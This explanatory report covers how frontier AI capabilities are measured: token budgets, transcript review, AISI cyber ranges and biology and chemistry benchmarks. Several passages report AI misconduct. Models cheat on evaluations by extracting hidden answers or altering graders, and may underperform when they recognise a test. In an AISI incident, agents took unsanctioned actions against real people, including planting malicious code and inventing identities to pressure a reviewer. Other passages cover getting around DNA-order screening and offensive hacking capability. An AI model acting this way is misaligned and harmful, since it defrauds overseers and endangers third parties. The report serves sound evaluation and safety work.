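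Evaluators can raise the budget in steps and watch for the score to level off. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as level if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) likewise says that a raw score is enough only if a larger budget would barely change it.

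A fixed cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. According to *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute and millions on work that takes an hour. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% time horizon on the hacking tasks (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

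A score that has levelled off can still underestimate a model's skill. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of steps, or poor handling of the model's memory, can make a score level off just as a lack of skill can.

### Poor tools, refusals and broken tasks

Faults in an agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and feedback, can look like faults in the model. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of this from several testing organisations. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. On SWE-bench, changes to the scaffold raised the best models' performance by as much as 20%. Developers also increasingly tune their models to work with their own scaffolds, so a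 model that does badly in another organisation's scaffold may do much better in its developer's scaffold.

Refusals also lower scores. A model may decline a hacking task outright or stop engaging without explanation, and a scoring program records a failure either way. Researchers at AISI found that they had been underestimating models' hacking skill for this reason. Refusals are still relevant to safety as evidence about safeguards, but someone who gets past the safeguards can use the underlying skill.

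Broken tasks, like those in the SWE-bench Verified audit, limit how high even a skilled model can score. A model that has the skill may also underperform when it recognises a test.

### Good elicitation practice

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers try to remove other causes of a low score. They keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions only for testing, because even people with few resources can often get around the restrictions on a released model. They may also train these versions further on the skill of concern. They ask the teams that trained the model which prompts and tools get the best performance from it.

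How hard evaluators need to try to draw out a skill depends on the attacker. If the worry is a novice with a chatbot, tests with common tools and well-known tricks for evading safeguards are probably enough. A state could build its own scaffold, spend heavily on computing and, if it obtained the model itself, retrain it. Fine-tuning is clearly warranted for models released for download, since anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune them. To represent the strongest attackers, it seems sensible to try several scaffolds on practice tasks and use the best one for the test.

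When the model still fails, the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting the remaining problems by how easily someone could overcome them. Bad prompts and missing tools are easy to fix. Some limits would stop most attackers but not one with special resources, and others are real gaps in the model's ability. Only these real gaps support a claim that the skill is missing. Even then, an attacker might fill the gap with a second model. Evaluators usually test one model at a time, so they can miss the danger of combining a model that plans well with another that carries out plans well.

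Developers also need a margin for later improvement, because people often find better ways to use a model within months of its release. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards at a score of 50%, and better elicitation has added 12 points on similar tests in the past. A score of 42% should then concern the developer, because a similar gain could raise it to 54%. Alternatively, the developer can give each result an expiry date and retest the model when that date arrives.

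Heavy elicitation can make a score overstate what a novice could get from a model, for example when evaluators tell the model whether each answer is right and let it try hundreds of times. Publishing the test conditions with the score lets readers judge which attackers the result applies to.

### Reading the transcripts

To find out why a model failed, evaluators can use log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's recorded instructions, actions, reasoning, final answer and grade. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, some dozens of pages long, that found refusals, faulty tools and distinctive ways of failing.

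Kirgis and colleagues argue in a May 2026 paper that no evaluation of agents is credible without this work. They recommend that evaluators first decide what they want to learn, since finding one rare and dangerous action takes different methods from estimating how often tools fail. Evaluators then check that the record is complete, write a rubric for spotting the behaviour, and compare its labels with human judgements on transcripts they did not use to write it. Finally, they compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. For example, if agents took shortcuts almost only in failed runs, the shortcuts did not inflate the score.

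The team tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a harmless test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They used results from 13 models and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They flagged as suspicious the tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Two language models judged whether the failed answers should have passed, and the team then checked each task by hand.

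Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults.

The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The result therefore depends on whether the right tasks were removed. A search that starts from tasks agents fail will tend to raise scores, because a hard task can look broken, and the automated rubric ignored runs that had wrongly passed. An earlier review by a team at Amazon partly supports the selection, since it flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among those removed. The language models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, so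 an evaluator who relied on it alone would have discarded many fair tests.

Transcripts can also show progress that the final score does not reflect. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents that wrote tests for their own code did better on intermediate steps. Almost no agent solved a whole problem, however, so this benefit did not appear in the scores. In a test of a hazardous skill, a transcript could show that a run that scored zero completed the hardest step and then stopped because of a mistyped file name.

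Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that log analysis only replaces one source of error with another, because language models read most of the logs and make mistakes too. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. This is plausible for a refusal or a missing program, but less so for an error that takes expertise to spot, which a model grader may not recognise.

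### When cheating distorts the score

The same reading can show that a score is too high. Agents have found published answers online, copied fixes from later versions of a project, and altered the program that graded them. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill.

It is often unclear how to treat a run in which the model cheated. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

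METR's standard method marks these runs, in which the model cheated, as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes gives more than 270 hours. The estimate therefore varies more than twentyfold depending on how METR treats the cheating.

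Each treatment involves a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved, and the 270-hour figure is far too high if it cheated because it was stuck. In a test of hacking, "cheating" is an awkward label, because breaking into the grading system takes some of the skill that the evaluators want to measure. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer rules may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

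METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best competing models. This may well be right, but METR based it mainly on other test results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

### Realistic tools and safe tests

Thorough elicitation means giving a capable model powerful tools and removing its safeguards, which can make the test itself dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a case from July, when the institute was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

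In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing changes, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

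A faulty prompt contributed to the incident by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. The incident also undermined the measurements, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent attempts.

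AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Testers now have to justify connecting an agent to the internet, which used to be the default in hacking tests. In a follow-up later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

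A test environment that is meant to be offline has to actually be offline. OpenAI described a separate case in which Irregular, a company that tests its models, ran hacking challenges that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error let the models reach the public internet.

Tighter controls make a test less realistic, though evaluators can restore some realism by placing copies of common tools and documentation inside the closed network. They can't easily reproduce everything an agent might find by searching, so failing the test is weaker evidence that the skill is missing. Changing the controls also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model took a test with an open connection in June and another took it behind the new controls in October, a lower score for the second might reflect only the change in conditions.

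## What have unfamiliar simulated networks shown about AI hacking skill?

AISI has tested AI models' hacking skill since 2023 and has had to keep writing harder tasks as models improved. In 2026 it ran several models of different strengths on the same simulated networks, so its results can help show whether partial scores give warning of full success.

### Narrow tasks in four tiers

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular hacking skill in a self-contained setting. AISI uses 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks to compare newer models with older ones, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Eighteen of the 70 suit people with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 are at apprentice level (roughly one to three years' experience), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years) and eight at expert level (ten years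 or more).

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on tasks at this level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The comparison set has only eight tasks in this top tier, so a single task moves the score by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate time horizons, as METR does for software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed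 well above both trends.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite can't measure how long a task it could complete. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, with few timings for the six longest, and used experts' estimates for the rest.

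AISI keeps the small token budget partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The published figures therefore describe what models can do with few tokens.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model that solves isolated challenges may still fail at a long attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute stopped relying on adapted public challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely represented the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI began to build its own cyber ranges instead.

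The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four connected parts. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach and copy protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted a 32-step route, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far each run got. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

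Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones and never finished. In April, AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview it had tested averaged 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of its 10 runs, which no model had done before.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so its score of zero is little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial systems used in power stations and factories.

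AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 alone is weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, about 45%, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more plausible. Either way, pooling the results as "9 out of 20 for Mythos Preview" would not describe either version. AISI notes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, so a developer who relies on a test of an early checkpoint may release a more capable model than the one evaluators tested.

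### Kimi K3 on the same range

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. Governments therefore want to know how close such models are to mounting a whole attack before the models can do so reliably.

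CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the two best models in earlier tests had finished six and seven.

Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. On that evidence alone, it could be a weak model that got lucky or as good as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. The number of steps it completed narrows this down. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking, which averaged 11 steps, but it typically stopped far short of the leading US models. A developer of a defensive product could use this comparison even if no downloadable model had ever finished the range.

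CAISI found the same pattern on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The test gives credit for stages leading up to the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run their own code. Kimi K3 reached that outcome on none of the flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Pass/fail scoring would have given Kimi K3 zero, but with credit for the earlier stages it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

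### Did the step counts give warning?

The average number of steps completed showed that models were getting closer to finishing The Last Ones, but it was a poor guide to when a model would first finish it. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, probably averaged around 11 steps, since GLM-5.2 got about as far. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 three months later. At that pace, the average would have reached all 32 steps around the end of 2026, but the first completions came in April 2026, when the average was 22.

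This happened because the average reaches 32 only when every run succeeds. An attacker needs only one successful run, so it would be a mistake to wait for the average to approach the maximum.

The averages also hide how different the runs were. A finished run has 32 steps, which makes it possible to work out the average for the unfinished ones:

| Model | Average steps, all runs | Runs finished | Average steps, unfinished runs |
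|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got only about two steps further on average than Opus 4.6's. Most of its six-step lead came from the three runs that finished. A few steps in the middle of the route may have stopped many runs, and models that got past them may have often finished. The averages can't prove this, because runs may have stopped at many different places.

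Evaluators could check whether a single obstacle is holding a model back by reporting the share of runs that passed each milestone and by starting some runs just beyond the suspected obstacle. If Opus 4.6 had done well from that point, AISI would have known before April that one obstacle was stopping it. AISI cautions that a stall doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to stay on track during a long task.

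### What a larger budget changes

AISI plots completed steps against the number of tokens a model has used, up to 100 million per run. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Its 3 completions in 10 runs therefore apply only to a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

The token budget can also change how two models compare. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but it stalled on the harder steps that followed while Opus 4.6 continued. If AISI had stopped the runs at step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked like the best hacker.

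These budgets are affordable. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. To make a harder test, AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic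 and automatic security software on the machines.

A model can complete The Last Ones by finding and following a planted route of weaknesses. Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to find out whether a model could discover its own way through a network that specialists had designed to resist attack. The NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

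AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints. It ran the tests without an internet connection. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never succeeded. Engadget reports that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for The Last Ones.

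AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. The Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked and designed experiments to test them. They also built or repaired their own tools and combined what they learned about different systems. This behaviour is better evidence of skill on unfamiliar problems than the success rate alone, because a model can't follow a published solution if nobody has described the route.

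### Could earlier scores have predicted the jump?

Models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI predicted. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do so, and although it raised its forecasts of AI hacking skill throughout the year, progress still outpaced them, according to a statement relayed in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from Romania's CursDeGuvernare. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said afterwards.

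Between February and July 2026, the best models went from never finishing The Last Ones to finishing it more than half the time, and by July they averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps. By then the range was close to saturated, so a slightly stronger model and a vastly stronger one would both have scored close to 32.

Scores on narrow tasks also gave little indication of how the models would do on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in September. On individual tasks in simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On tasks about finding and exploiting software flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. GPT-6 Astra later solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, but a gap that large would still have been hard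 to predict from network-attack scores of 100% and 94%.

Irregular's longer scenarios showed a larger difference between the two models, which suggests that evaluators would forecast better from tasks that resemble the target in length and structure. Yet Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets, which would have suggested that it would fail on Zero Energy. The two results need not conflict, since "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, and the two testers used different targets and may have allowed different budgets.

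Independent evidence from earlier in the year also pointed to slower progress. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open test published in June with 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks, found that the best AI systems could complete a significant share of realistic attack tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That fairly described models that finished The Last Ones in 3 or 6 runs out of 10, but within months it was no longer a safe assumption about the best models.

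Another reason for the surprise is that the earlier ranges measured a somewhat different skill. A model that is excellent at following a planted route may not be able to find a route in a network where none was planted. Only a test without a planted route could measure this, and AISI had no earlier results on such a test to extrapolate from.

Removing the route also makes partial scoring harder, because evaluators can no longer list the steps in advance. They can still record intermediate outcomes that any successful attack would have to produce. If a network has several protected areas, for example, they can report how many a model gained control of. With such a record for GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could tell whether the model was close to succeeding in July or had barely started, and would have data to forecast from when it builds the next range.

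### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

The setup error is the most important limit on the result. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first taking over any outside machines, though they still had no login details. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", in a passage that Mathur quotes. The test is therefore evidence of what the Astra models can do inside a well-protected network, but provides little evidence about whether they could have got in.

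The error also weakens AISI's failed forecast as evidence of surprising progress, because the forecast was for a harder range than the one the models faced. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. AISI plans to correct the error and run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

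No person or AI system was watching the network or responding to alerts. In a real company, a security team could cut off a compromised machine or change its passwords. The team might have plenty of time to notice the attack and respond, since GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, though a run that long could also span a weekend when nobody is looking. Evading detection is the skill that would matter most against a live security team. On Irregular's tests of that skill, GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, scored 52%, barely higher than the 51% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't solve it.

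AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get from the public version. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring, or obtain a similarly capable model without them.

The network differed from most real ones in ways that probably made the test easier. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. But the network also had no real users or forgotten old computers, which often give attackers a way into real companies, so the test may have been harder in this respect.

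AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled attacker might only save some time, while a novice might be able to attempt something that was previously far beyond them. AISI noted that the results might improve with a person guiding the agent, a larger budget, or better software around the model.

### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written by Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer. Haigh accepted the main limits. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results provide no evidence that "a model could evade a capable security operations team".

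He nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help, because the NCSC regularly sees weaker security than Zero Energy had. A model therefore doesn't need to defeat a well-run company to cause harm. This judgement comes from people who inspect real networks, and it could not have been inferred from the range results. Nobody has tested it by measuring how often the models would succeed against a representative sample of companies.

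Haigh advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also urged them to fix security flaws within hours instead of days, to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and to watch continuously for intruders. He acknowledged that little of this advice was new but said it had become urgent.

He expected downloadable models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, because such models have trailed the best closed ones by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so the same lag would put them between January and March 2027. The estimate assumes that the lag stays about the same. AISI based its own figure of four to seven months on two downloadable models that matched closed ones from November 2025 and February 2026, and it warned that this did not show whether later models would reproduce the larger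 jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview's first three completions, which suggests that downloadable models can reproduce at least part of those jumps.

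## What have new biology and chemistry tasks shown?

Evaluators can't safely let an AI model attempt a complete biological or chemical attack, so they test parts of a threat pathway, often with proxy tasks. Most early tests were exams. By late 2026, evaluators were also asking models to build software tools, predict unpublished results and run simulated laboratories.

### Exam questions

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, published LAB-Bench in 2024. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about everyday biology research, such as reading figures, searching databases and correcting mistakes in written protocols. Working biologists outscored the models of the time in most categories. Test-takers could answer that they had too little information, so the developers reported coverage (the share of questions a model answered) and precision (the share of those answers that were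 right). Accuracy is the product of the two.

Many questions in tests like this have since become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory and found that many tasks no longer separate newer models from older ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks, so an average over all the tasks would understate those gains. Developers can also make old questions harder by removing the answer options. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of LAB-Bench's protocol questions, which a model can't answer by ruling out alternatives.

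The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and other researchers released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and some require knowledge that people usually pick up through lab work. For each question, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

This rule makes the scores look low. The expert baseline is 21.6%, even though the experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model a score of about 61%. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts would have judged about 74% of statements correctly and the model about 91%. The model is clearly ahead, but by less than the nearly threefold difference in scores suggests.

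GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score. Both results were only about three points above GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio saw no large jump in biological capability.

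Test conditions can also cause differences of a few points. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's reported score on the specialised-biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The model had taken the test with web search, while the comparison models had not.

### Accuracy and willingness to answer

A model's score depends on how evaluators count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 70 right. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong, 86% if they are left out, and 90% if they count as right. The first figure is closest to what an ordinary user would get. The other two are estimates of what someone could get after removing the safeguards, and both could be wrong, because the model might have failed every question it refused, or refused mostly easy ones.

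OpenAI provided a useful comparison in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model offered only to approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but a different limit on what it will answer. Infobae reports that on one test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. This correction is rough because the scores use each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts, but it suggests that the 15-point gap came from refusals rather than a difference in knowledge.

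How refusals are scored can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on this test as an indication of "High" capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, but 85.0% when OpenAI took the more cautious approach of counting refusals as correct.

SecureBio found an even larger change in willingness when it tested whether agents could get around the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% and 72.8% respectively, so skill had changed little between model generations.

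In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI). Experts prepared the questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis and could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private.

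FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models were typically 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. It gives no expert baseline, so it is unclear how a chemist would compare.

The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. A safeguard that relies on the model to recognise dangerous questions would fail if the model still answered them. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't measure uplift.

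### From questions to whole tasks

A model can answer questions about each part of a job and still fail to put the parts together. AISI found that models answered biology questions well but struggled with the full design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Every part of the design must be correct and work with the others, so a model that knows most of what it needs can still produce a useless design. AISI tested earlier models, so the result is more useful as a warning about relying on exam scores than as evidence of what current models can't do.

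SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives AI agents separate computer tasks that form part of assembling viral DNA. SecureBio compared the agents with PhD biologists who had at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two in programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the best models consistently matched or beat these experts on well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. The comparison shows that the models can compete with qualified people on some individual steps, but it isn't evidence that they can complete the whole sequence.

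In April 2026, SecureBio tested another model before release and saw a similar difference between knowledge tests and agentic tasks. The model beat every expert score on the knowledge tests. It also performed strongly on the agentic tasks, but SecureBio called those results "less conclusive".

### Rebuilding a biological AI tool

Biologists also use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers keep their code private to prevent misuse, but this offers little protection if an AI agent can rebuild the tool. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity researchers used to separate the risk that chatbots would help novices from the risk that specialised tools would help experts do more. They argue that coding agents could connect the two risks by helping people build or modify harmful tools.

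AISI and SecureBio tested a harmless version of this step. In October 2026, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked four AI agents to rebuild selected functions of three tools:

- a commercial tool with private code that proposes new drug-like molecules;
- ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, which takes the shape of a protein and proposes a sequence of building blocks for it;
- RFdiffusion3, released in 2025, which generates new protein shapes.

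The agents received suitable training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that described the tool. They had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet connection. They could choose any design and measure their own progress, but the final test data stayed on a separate computer. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts.

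The team scored each rebuilt tool by "reproduction fidelity", which is its score as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure. For the molecule tool, the measure was the share of 100,000 outputs that were chemically valid. For ProteinMPNN, it was how closely the proposed sequences matched those of natural proteins. For RFdiffusion3, it was the share of generated shapes that passed a computer check of whether a protein could fold into them.

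The table gives the average fidelity of the three attempts with the full paper. The last row shows what the original developers' training code achieved in the same 12 hours on the same type of processor.

| Agent | Molecule tool (%) | ProteinMPNN (%) | RFdiffusion3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6, by looking up known shapes |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
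| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |
| Original code, same time limit | not available | 89 | 0 |

The ProteinMPNN results are the strongest. The average of 92.0% is slightly better than the developers' own code achieved in the same time, and Claude Opus 5 also beat the released tool. Its version isn't necessarily better overall, because the agent knew which measure would be scored and could optimize for it.

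For the molecule tool, 100% is less impressive. Nearly every molecule was valid, so all four agents scored about the same. A valid molecule obeys basic chemical rules but may have no useful effect.

The RFdiffusion3 scores are the most misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original tool, but it had built a lookup table instead of training a tool to generate new shapes, and 86–98% of its shapes were nearly identical to known proteins. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60.0%, but almost all the shapes in its two strongest attempts lacked a common structural feature that 98 of the original tool's 100 shapes had. The simpler shapes may have passed the check more easily. Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted none of the 24 attempts as a clear success.

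The results also didn't show that the agents lacked the skill. The original code scored zero under the same time limit, so the task may have been impossible in 12 hours, at least without changes to the training method. Evaluators could find out by giving agents more time, and attempts were cheap enough to make this practical. The average attempt cost $12.73 for the molecule tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3.

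It is also unclear how much the agents remembered. The code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 is public and may have been in their training data. A language model reviewed the records of the 72 attempts and found clear signs of recall in 7 and possible signs in another 17. Of these 24, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied tool. The agents' code rarely matched the original word for word, but an agent could remember a method without copying any code.

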